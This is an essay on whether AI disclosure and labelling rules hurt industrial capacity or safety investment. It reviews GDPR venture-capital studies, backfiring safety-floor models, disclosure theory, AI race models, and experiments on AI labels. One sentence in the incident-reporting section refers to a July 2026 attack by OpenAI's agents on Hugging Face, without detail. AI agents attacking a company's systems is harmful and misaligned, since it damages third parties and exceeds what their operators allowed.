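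The first major study of this kind was *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, which used two databases of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals for EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes an American boom a less likely explanation for the drop.

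The 26.1% figure is a fall in the number of deals in the first year of enforcement, and the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six. Advocates have since used it to suggest a larger effect. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, presents what appears to be the same figure as a fall in investment since the law's enactment, next to a cumulative investment gap that it calculates through 2024.

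Some of the same economists later compared American and EU investors. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jia, Jin and colleagues found that EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.63% in number and 13.15% in value, relative to deals for American ventures. Deals by EU investors also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. According to NBER's summary of that version, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investment fell by about $1.6 billion a year, and the decline moderated over time. Draghi's 2024 report put venture investment in AI in 2023 at $68 billion in the United States and $8 billion in the EU. Even if all $1.6 billion had been meant for AI, it would be less than 3% of that $60 billion gap, although the estimate comes from earlier years, when the market was smaller.

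These comparisons can exaggerate a loss. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a year, and a European law leads investors to move ten of them across the Atlantic, leaving Europe with 90 and the United States with 110. The comparison gives an effect of minus 20, twice what Europe lost, because the law also raised the US total. Jia and her co-authors expected US investors to shift towards assets that the GDPR did not affect, so this is a real possibility.

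In a revised version under the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) add a third comparison, between industries more and less exposed to data rules. They test whether data-heavy industries fell behind others by more in Europe than in the United States, which removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally. They find a 19.2% relative decline in financing rounds that included US investors but no EU ones. This is the most careful of the three designs but the least informative about total investment, because a European start-up that raised the same money from a mixed group of investors would drop out of the count. The earlier version found that mixed groups became more common after the GDPR.

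The evidence on new products is weaker. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, dispute this. They note that Google was carrying out its first big purge of outdated and low-quality apps at the time, that the number of apps started to fall more than a month before enforcement began, and that Apple's store saw no similar drop. The last point is hard to answer, because developers on Apple's store faced the same law. They accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but doubt that anyone can separate its effect from that of Google's purge without Google's data.

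Investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50% after the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals. Wagman called this increase a potential long-term countervailing effect. A law can therefore reduce a country's overall industrial capacity while increasing its investment in security, which is one reason to measure the two separately.

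### Why data protection is an imperfect guide

The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which companies need to make their products. A start-up may have to obtain consent before it collects the data, let users withdraw or erase it, and redesign a product that depends on it. Fines can reach 4% of global revenue. Jia told INFORMS that the law could make it more costly to obtain data and to sell products based on it. A disclosure rule does not restrict inputs in this way, since a developer that publishes its safety framework can still train the same model on the same data with the same chips.

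The closest parallel in the AI Act is probably the duty to publish a summary of the training data. A copyright owner could use the summary to decide whether to sue, and a developer that expected lawsuits might leave some data out of training. Publication would then affect the supply of data through copyright law. Publishing safety plans and incident reports has no obvious equivalent effect.

Disclosure rules are more likely to share the GDPR's uncertainty. Investors in 2018 did not know which products complied with the GDPR, because courts had yet to test its standards and large platforms announced their own approaches only around the date of enforcement. A vague disclosure rule could also make investors hesitate. For example, an investor in a small publishing company might wonder how much human review exempts an AI-written article from the EU's labelling duty. Guidelines and codes of practice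 should reduce this uncertainty, and Draghi's comment about the codes suggests that they did for the largest developers.

The two kinds of rule also apply to different companies. The GDPR covers even a three-person start-up if it handles Europeans' personal data, while the heaviest developer disclosure duties apply only above high thresholds of computing power or revenue. Most developers above those thresholds are large and foreign to Europe, so these duties fall mostly on the kind of company that Draghi complains regulation favours. Content-labelling duties cover small companies too, since neither the EU's nor California's now has a minimum size. The AI Act does give small firms lighter documentation requirements and lower fines. ITIF's *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) opposes this relief on the ground that a rule too onerous for small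 firms should not bind large ones either.

Venture deals and apps are only part of industrial capacity, and none of these studies measured data centres, chip factories or power supply. A developer can't avoid the AI Act by building its data centre in Texas, because the Act also covers foreign providers. But European start-ups are at a disadvantage in one way. They tend to sell at home first, so European rules cover more of their early business than of an American rival's.

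### Other causes of Europe's gap

The table compares regions using the few dated figures available. The 2016 row comes from *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), the 2023 row from Draghi's report and the 2024 row from his speech. The last row is calculated from percentages that eco, a German internet industry association, attributes to EU-funded research.

| Measure | EU | United States | China |
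|---|---|---|---|
| All venture capital, 2016 | €6.5bn | €39.4bn | not given |
| Venture capital in AI, 2023 | $8bn | $68bn | $15bn |
| Large foundation models produced, 2024 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Venture capital in AI, 2020–2025 | about €45bn | about €452bn | not given |

American venture investment was already six times Europe's two years before GDPR enforcement began. Nearly all of the figures also predate the AI Act's disclosure duties. Investors could have reacted in advance, but Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the GDPR had much smaller effects between its enactment and its enforcement than afterwards. In 2024, China had binding rules on generative AI and produced five times as many large models as the EU. None of this shows that rules are harmless, because we cannot tell from totals what Europe would have invested without them.

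The last row also shows how much of the gap is not specific to AI. Venture investors put 34% of their money into AI in the United States and 18% in the EU. If European investors had matched the American share, they would have put in about €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American total. The rest of the gap exists because Europe has much less venture capital overall. Jia and colleagues cite annual venture investment of 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, and count 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion and 11 European ones.

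Draghi attributed the American lead in AI mostly to the size of its cloud companies and the availability of venture capital. He blamed Europe's lag on its small pension funds, shortage of technical graduates, emigration of skilled people and divided market. He counted regulation as part of that division because rules diverge across 27 countries, a problem that a single EU-wide disclosure duty might even reduce. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the legal scholar Anu Bradford also blames punitive bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

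Energy matters far more to data centres than disclosure paperwork does. Draghi said in 2025 that industrial power cost on average more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and that power made up as much as 40% of a data centre's operating costs. At that upper limit, halving the price of power would cut a European data centre's operating costs by a fifth. Approved cross-border power links also take more than ten years to build, and permits account for half of that time, so the rules that hold back European capacity here are about permits rather than disclosure.

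The EU also committed public money to AI computing while the AI Act was in force. According to Computer Weekly, its 2025 plans included €50 billion in guarantees for private investors. According to Draghi, they also included at least five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. Bird & Bird's *Competitiveness Compass outlines vision for Europe's digital future* describes a network of AI Factories that would open nine supercomputers to start-ups and researchers. Regulation evidently did not stop governments from planning this investment, though they might have planned more without it, and the plans do not guarantee working data centres.

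Europe's record with chips is a reason for caution about blaming disclosure rules for weak industrial capacity. A programme approved in 2023 divided €8 billion of public money among 56 companies in 14 countries, an average of about €140 million per company, and no disclosure rule caused that division. Japan, by contrast, put $12 billion into a single chipmaker, Rapidus. The EU's auditors say the EU is "very unlikely" to meet its target of a 20% share of world chip production by 2030.

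### Whether lighter rules would secure a lead

In the United States, opponents of AI rules often argue that the country has to stay ahead of China. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it holds only if moving faster for a while produces a lasting lead, oversight slows development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

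Abiri thinks the lead would not last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He attributes this to falling computing costs, the open release of models and researchers changing employers. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. His figures end in early 2025 and may be out of date, since the field changes quickly.

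Abiri's evidence also concerns the quality of models, while the industrial argument is about capacity. A country with ten times its rival's computing power can serve more customers and run more AI agents, even if their best models are equally good. The evidence therefore counts against the hope that deregulation would secure a lasting lead in models, but it doesn't show that a country gains nothing by building more data centres.

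Abiri's evidence that oversight places little burden on companies is mixed. Companies that completed testing in a British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial of new products, received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The trial may not have caused the difference, though, because stronger companies may have been more likely to enter and finish it. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He also reports that China delayed Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. A delay like that could well persuade a company to build elsewhere, but it results from a requirement to wait for approval, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's labelling duty imposes.

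## Can a weak rule lead developers to invest less in safety?

A rule that costs almost nothing to follow can still reduce safety investment if it changes what a developer gains by investing. The clearest demonstration concerns a weak minimum safety standard for companies that build products on someone else's model. Disclosure rules set no such standard, and economic theory gives reasons to expect either more or less investment under them.

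### How a weak safety floor can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that build an AI product one after the other. A general developer makes a model and brings its safety to a level b0. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes, and raises its safety to b1. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. In the simplest version their payoffs are

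U_G = d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

U_D = (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

U_G is the developer's payoff and U_D is the specialist's. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the developer's share of it is d. The costs c0 and c1 determine how expensive safety work is for each company. The formulas square the amount of work, so each additional unit costs more than the one before.

Suppose the companies split revenue equally under a fixed contract, so d = 0.5, and let r = 2 and c0 = c1 = 1. These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated from the formulas rather than findings of the paper.

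The specialist moves last and adds safety until a little more would cost as much as the extra revenue it would bring, which happens 0.5 above the developer's level. The developer can predict this, and its own best choice is also 0.5. Final safety is therefore 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. The product already exceeds that level, but the law changes what would happen if the developer did no safety work. Without the law, the specialist would stop at 0.5 and the developer would lose revenue. With the law, the specialist has to reach 0.9 alone, and it will because it still makes a small profit. The developer then gets revenue of 0.9 at no cost, more than the 0.75 it gets by investing, so it stops investing and final safety falls to 0.9.

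| Safety floor | Developer's level, b0 | Final safety, b1 | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on the specialist | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on the developer, 1.2 on the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.75 and 1.0 makes the product less safe. A floor below 0.75 has no effect, because the developer would earn less by relying on it than by investing. A floor just above 0.75 reduces final safety the most, by almost a quarter. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), the paper's first author defines a "weak" floor as one at or below the level the companies would have reached without regulation.

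A safety floor of 1.2 on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but it cuts the developer's safety spending from 0.25 to 0.01, and the specialist only breaks even. Floors on both companies make the product equally safe and leave both companies better off than with no law.

The companies could not reach that outcome by promising each other to invest more. Suppose they agreed on levels of 0.6 and 1.2 without a law to enforce them. Once the developer had invested, the specialist could stop at 1.1 and earn 0.85 instead of 0.84. The developer would then earn 0.74, less than it earned originally, so it would not keep to the agreement either. A law that binds both companies solves this problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

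They prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is narrower if the developer's share is small. If the developer's share in the example above were 20%, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would backfire.

In a June 2025 version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Some weak floors still backfire if the market already rewards some investment in both. Floors can also backfire when the companies negotiate their shares of revenue after learning of the rule. The researchers simulated almost 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and found backfiring under all three bargaining methods they tried. Floors on both companies can backfire too if they are badly chosen, but a floor on the developer alone does not.

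### Why a similar model finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. Its model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use the provider's AI model in their products. Accidents such as bad advice from a chatbot cost the firms money, and both the provider and the firms can make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The provider invests first, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much safety work to add, and they compete for customers.

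In this model, a floor on the firms never reduces the provider's investment. If the firms would have met the floor without the provider's help, nothing changes. A stricter floor can lead the provider to invest more.

Tsoy says the disagreement arises because the earlier model uses stylised quadratic costs and does not directly model competition or bargaining. How the developer is paid appears to matter most. In the earlier model, the developer receives a preset share of revenue and pays none of the specialist's safety costs. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after it has invested, and the fee depends on how much profit the firm expects to keep after paying for its own safety work. A provider that leaves more safety work to the firm therefore gets a lower fee.

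In the worked example, the rule no longer backfires if only the payment changes. Suppose the developer invests first, and the companies then agree on a fixed fee that equally splits the revenue that will remain after the specialist's safety costs. Without a law, the developer still invests 0.5. Once the fee is fixed, the specialist keeps all extra revenue, so it now adds 1.0, which brings final safety to 1.5. The developer earns 0.75.

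A floor of 1.35 on the specialist would then be 90% of the unregulated level, as 0.9 was before. If the developer stopped investing, the specialist would have to spend 1.82 of its 2.70 revenue to meet the floor. The developer's half of the remaining 0.88 would be 0.44, much less than the 0.75 it earns by investing, so it keeps investing and safety stays at 1.5. This version keeps the quadratic costs and has only one specialist, so neither feature is enough to cause backfiring. More generally, a floor can only reduce the total that the companies divide, so a developer whose fee is a fixed fraction of that total cannot gain by relying on the floor.

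Real contracts could resemble either model. A developer that charges every customer the same published price gives no discount to a medical software company that has to do extra testing. This is closer to the case where weak floors backfire. A large customer that negotiates its own contract can demand a lower price if the model needs more work. Customers may also be able to switch to a safer model from another developer, which Laufer and colleagues leave to future research.

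Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety even without regulation, because it receives only part of the benefit its work creates for customers. He suggests subsidies as one remedy. His analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. He also warns that a very strict floor could drive the provider out of the market.

Both models assume that a company further down the chain can do the safety work that the developer leaves undone. This is reasonable for mistakes in medical summaries, but an app maker cannot protect model weights stored on the developer's servers. The developer would have nobody to leave that work to, so a weak rule is unlikely to reduce the security of model weights in this way.

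### Why disclosure is not a safety floor

A disclosure rule does not set a minimum for b0 or b1, so neither model directly predicts its effects. According to the article in Fast Company Middle East, the backfiring model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The EU's labelling duty applies to companies that use AI systems, but it doesn't require those systems to be safer. A developer therefore cannot cut its own safety work and rely on the labelling rule to make its customers do that work instead.

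SB 53's penalty for breaking a safety framework comes closer to a floor, but it applies to the developer, and the backfiring result requires a floor on the specialist. The developer also chooses what level to promise. In the original worked example, it would not promise more than the 0.5 it already provides, because promising 0.6 without a matching duty on the specialist would reduce its payoff from 0.75 to 0.74. A promise of 0.5 would add no investment at first, but it could make a later cut more expensive.

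### When effort moves to what others can measure

A 1991 theory by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom applies more closely to disclosure. In it, a worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer offers larger rewards for the measured tasks, the worker may put less effort into the others. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may teach less of what the test leaves out.

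A disclosure law could affect an AI developer in the same way. If customers and officials judge the company by the tests in its safety report, managers may run more of those tests and cut back on long-term alignment research that would not appear in any report.

A small invented model shows when this would happen. Let t1 be the developer's effort on published tests and t2 its effort on unpublished research. Its payoff is

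v1·t1 + v2·t2 − ½(t1² + t2² + 2k·t1·t2)

where v1 and v2 are the rewards for each unit of effort. If k is positive, doing more of one task makes the other more expensive, perhaps because the same people do both. If k is negative, each task makes the other cheaper. Suppose both rewards start at 1 and a disclosure law raises the reward for published tests to 1.5.

| k | Tests before | Tests after | Research before | Research after |
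|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

The law displaces research only when k is positive. Even if k is 0.5, testing gains twice as much effort as research loses, so total safety would fall only if a unit of research protected people more than twice as well as a unit of testing. That could be true if the tests had become routine and the research might solve a basic problem, but a critic of the law has to argue for it.

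k is probably positive just after a law takes effect, when specialists are scarcest. It could become negative over time if test results tell researchers what to work on. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested ways to limit the problem, including weaker rewards for the measured task and giving tasks that are easy to measure to different people from those that are hard to measure. A developer could follow the second suggestion by creating a separate reporting team, provided it could find the staff.

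SB 53 itself may reward testing only weakly, because each developer decides which tests to promise and gains no legal benefit from running more. Larger rewards would have to come from customers, investors or staff who read the reports. Studies of other industries with disclosure rules can show whether readers respond strongly enough to make companies shift their effort.

### When silence counts as bad news

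Another theory suggests that companies with good results will publish them even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in separate papers in 1981. Suppose the safety of each developer's model is worth between 0 and 100 to customers, with every value equally likely. If no developer publishes evidence, customers assume the average, 50, so developers above 50 gain by publishing. Customers then realise that the silent developers are all below 50 and assume an average of 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst have nothing to gain by publishing, and customers treat silence as a sign of poor safety.

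If this theory described the AI industry, a disclosure law would change little, because developers would already publish and have a reason to invest in results worth publishing. But the theory holds only if publishing is free and customers know that the developer has evidence, can check it, and care about the result. Customers must also draw the right conclusion when a developer publishes nothing.

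Many developers stay silent if these conditions are relaxed. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this happens when disclosure is costly. If publishing costs 10 in the example, developers below 20 stay silent. Customers value silent developers at 10 on average, which is also what a developer at 20 would have left after paying to publish. Ronald Dye considered in 1985 the case where customers cannot tell whether a silent company has any evidence. If they believe that half of all developers have not run the test, a developer that has run it will hide any result below about 41, because its silence could also mean that it has no result to publish.

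AI safety seems to violate more than one of the conditions. Outsiders often cannot repeat a developer's tests and may not know whether it has looked for a particular dangerous ability. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who never bought the product, so customers may not pay much to avoid it. A disclosure law can reveal weak safety practices that the market would have left hidden, which is the main reason to expect such a law to increase investment in safety. SB 53 also penalises some false statements, although its good-faith exception limits that protection.

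A duty to publish test results can discourage companies from testing. If a developer is free to skip a test but would have to publish a bad result, it may choose not to run the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument about product quality in 1985. In AI, skipping the test would directly displace safety work, since such tests are part of it.

Under SB 53, a company could reduce the number of bad results it has to report by promising fewer tests. Readers can at least see which risks the company's framework omits, and may treat a missing test as a bad sign. Lawmakers can prevent companies from avoiding tests in this way by requiring the tests as well as the results, as the EU does in Article 55 of the AI Act.

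### When rivals can see each other's progress

Disclosure also informs competitors. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in which more information can make a disaster more likely. Bova, Müller and Harack restate and extend the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

Each firm in the race has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the benefits for everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad losing to a rival is for a firm compared with a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 means losing is half as bad as a disaster.

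If every firm's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose full safety and still win. Disclosure could therefore be dangerous if it showed the leader that a rival was close behind.

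However, developers already know a good deal about their own capability. A disclosure law might add knowledge of their rivals. The table gives the average risk of disaster for two firms with enmity at 0.5, calculated from the model's rules and assuming that every capability between zero and the maximum is equally likely.

| Maximum capability | Firms know nobody's capability | Each firm knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
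|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Most of the extra risk comes from firms learning their own capability. Also publishing everyone else's capability reduces the risk when the maximum capability is 1 and raises it slightly when the maximum is 2. A leading firm that sees it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, while one that sees it is only slightly ahead has a reason to neglect safety. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that AI companies become less safe when they learn about their rivals.

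Current laws also require developers to disclose only part of what matters in such a race. Safety frameworks and transparency reports need not show how soon a developer's next model will be ready. Competitors can learn much of the rest by using a model after its release. A report that a model has unexpectedly strong abilities could still alarm a rival, and that risk would grow if a law required developers to publish details of models in training.

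Bova and colleagues propose a remedy that does not involve secrecy, called a "windfall clause". Firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes, so losing the race matters less. If each firm pledged half its winnings and valued the donated half as highly as money it kept, effective enmity would fall by half. The leader that was 0.1 ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Bova and colleagues find that firms are often more willing to join such an agreement when they know each other's capabilities, so disclosure could help them cooperate. This result assumes the firms trust each other to pay.

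### Whether the reports reveal anything

All these theories assume that disclosure gives its readers useful information. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 newspaper column, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer doubts that current AI laws do so. Regulators cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the company knows this and acts strategically. In his view, rules that put the same duties on every company produce paperwork without showing which companies are risky. If he is right, developers bear the compliance costs and the public gets little additional safety.

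He proposes that regulators offer companies a choice instead. A developer could open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for light regulation, or keep its information private and accept strict liability for any harm it caused. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs any developer $5 million, and that a risky developer also expects to pay $200 million in penalties for what the auditor finds. Under strict liability, a safe developer expects to pay $10 million in damages and a risky one $100 million. The safe developer would choose the audit and the risky one would choose liability, so the regulator could tell them apart by their choices.

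Liability deters harm only if a developer knows how risky its models are, and a start-up may not. It also cannot deter harm that a company is unable to pay for. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a $1 billion disaster, but a small developer might go bankrupt.

Fryer's main example of harm concerns the use of AI in hiring, not disclosure. He says that legal risk has led companies he works with to abandon hiring algorithms that chose candidates on merit better than people did. The Illinois law he discusses restricts the use of AI by prohibiting discriminatory outcomes in hiring. He also cites fines under the EU AI Act of up to 7% of global revenue, but the maximum for breaking the transparency duties in Article 50 is 3%.

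His criticism applies better to safety frameworks, in which companies describe themselves, than to incident reports, which describe specific events that officials can check against accounts from victims or other companies. New York's RAISE Act, which he also cites, had not taken effect when he wrote, so he could not have known what its incident reports would reveal.

Incident reporting can still fail if the legal definitions leave out important events. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It warns that the EU's duty to report such incidents has important limits and that state laws may be poorly suited to similar events. This supports part of Fryer's criticism, but regulators could interpret the duty more broadly. Independent audits like those Illinois's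 SB 315 will require could help with the frameworks.

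## Do labels and published safety reports make people overconfident?

A transparency rule could reduce safety investment by making people overconfident. They would have to notice a label or safety report, infer more safety than it warrants, and then ask for or fund less protection. Experiments on AI labels provide some evidence that people make this mistaken inference, but the effect is small, and many other experiments find that disclosure makes people more suspicious. None of them measures whether these beliefs change funding for alignment or security.

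### When extra trust is a mistake

A person who trusts unlabelled images more after seeing labels on others may be reasoning correctly. Suppose half the images on a site are AI-generated. If the site labels a share s of the AI-generated images and never labels a real photograph, the chance that an unlabelled image is real is 1/(2 − s).

| Share of AI images that the site labels | Chance that an unlabelled image is real |
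|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

Suppose half the images on a site are AI-generated and the site labels 20% of those. An unlabelled image then has a 56% chance of being real, so users are right to trust unlabelled images slightly more than they would without labels. But a user who assumes the site labels 90% of AI images will be 91% sure that an unlabelled image is real, which is overconfident by 35 percentage points. An experiment that finds more trust in unlabelled content therefore has to show that the extra trust is unwarranted before it counts as evidence of overconfidence.

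Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, first made this argument about fact-checking. Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of false stories, so a headline without a warning may be one they found to be true or one they never checked. Readers who cannot tell which will believe it a little more than they would if no headline had a warning. The researchers' model predicts that this effect disappears if fact-checkers also mark the stories they find to be true, because an unmarked headline is then clearly unchecked.

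### Trust in content without a label

Pennycook and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,271 Americans, who each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw a "disputed" warning on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by about 3.2 points and raised belief in the others by about 1.1 points, according to a restatement of the results by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*

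In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues used a more noticeable "FALSE" tag and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Untagged headlines again benefited. When the researchers also tagged some true headlines "TRUE", the benefit disappeared and slightly reversed, as the model predicted. Many people who saw only "FALSE" tags said they thought someone had verified the untagged headlines. Far fewer of those who also saw "TRUE" tags thought so.

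Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 invented posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had happened. Two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

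Most of that increase may have been justified. Six of the nine unlabelled posts were real, compared with six of the 12 posts overall, so someone who knew only these proportions would have raised their belief in an unlabelled post from 50% to 67%. Participants did not know the proportions and could also judge each picture for themselves, but a rise of 2 points is small by comparison. Belief in the real photographs rose by 2.4 points, which made people more accurate. Belief in the unlabelled AI images, where extra trust does harm, rose by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the effect really differed between the two kinds of image.

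Even a small effect could do harm on a site that labels very little. If the estimates are right, labelling lowers belief in each labelled AI image by 9.1 points and raises belief in each unlabelled one by 1.1. A site that labelled fewer than about one in nine of its AI images would therefore raise total belief in them. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because users who see few labels have less reason to think an unlabelled image is real.

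Larger and smaller tests have produced different results on how general the effect is. In two experiments reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, 11,044 people judged political news posts, and labels on some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. Seeing labels made people more inclined to assume that an unlabelled image was human-made, but also more sceptical of images in general, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

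### People who treat the label as a verdict

An AI label doesn't indicate whether the claim accompanying an image is true, because people can post false claims with real photographs and true claims with AI images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people distinguish an image's origin from the truth of the claim. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 social media posts, with equal numbers of true and false claims and of real and AI images. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

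People tended to treat the label as a sign that the claim was false. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. The last result resembles the implied truth effect, although Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that labels may have drawn attention away from older tricks, such as presenting a real photograph out of context.

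Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The study's measure of this ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, roughly equivalent to a drop from 59% to 58% correct for someone who favours neither answer. The result only just reached statistical significance. All participants knew their task was to spot false claims, so they were probably more suspicious than they would be when scrolling through their phones.

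Participants rated how sure they were of each answer, and labels did not change these ratings. Where labels led people to make more errors, they were still about as sure of their answers, which is a mild form of overconfidence but far from the general complacency that the displacement argument depends on. The finding also counts against the European Commission's hope that labels will help people calibrate their trust, at least when they are judging whether a claim is true.

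Labels may be more popular than they are helpful. Three quarters of those who saw labels in the experiment wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% were opposed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues warn that users may overestimate how much labels protect them, and urge lawmakers not to drop other safeguards such as removing misinformation. Their experiment did not test whether seeing labels made people more willing to give up those safeguards.

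### Labels that reduce trust in accurate content

Labels can also make people underconfident. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels on misleading AI images. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. This was useful because the images were misleading, but the same effect would be harmful for accurate posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels made people less willing to believe and share posts even when the claims were true.

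In an experiment with 433 participants, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct science posts less credible. The Debrief reports that the label also made false posts more credible. By contrast, participants in a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues became better at rejecting false claims with labelled AI images. The results may differ because the science posts were text, and some readers may regard a computer as impartial on scientific questions. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

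People also distrust disclosed AI use outside news. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less because their work seemed less legitimate. This happened even when the audience already suspected the AI use. The paper also cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty, novelty and meaning if the caption attributed them to AI.

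These results make it harder to argue that labels make people trust AI too much. A label usually works as a warning, so most people trust the labelled item less. Any overconfidence has to come from people trusting items without labels more, and in the experiments that measured both effects, that increase was several times smaller than the drop in trust for labelled items.

### Labels that nobody notices

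Labels can't affect beliefs if people ignore them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. They also varied whether the photograph had a credit and whether the AI image had a label. Readers' demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed on average. Afterwards, many could not recall where the picture came from, and many believed the real photograph was AI-generated.

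Readers' beliefs about the picture's source mattered more than its true source. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if the photograph was real. Labels slightly reduced this penalty but did little to correct mistaken beliefs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the same suspicion. Among people who had seen only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed AI images without one. The question may have suggested the idea to them, but these respondents did not assume that the system labels every AI image.

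People also pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same computer security warning. People may also start to ignore AI labels as laws make them common, but the experiments with Instagram-style posts took about ten minutes each, so they can't show what happens after a year. Habituation would weaken the direct warning, and it might also weaken the implied authenticity effect, since someone who no longer notices labels has less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one.

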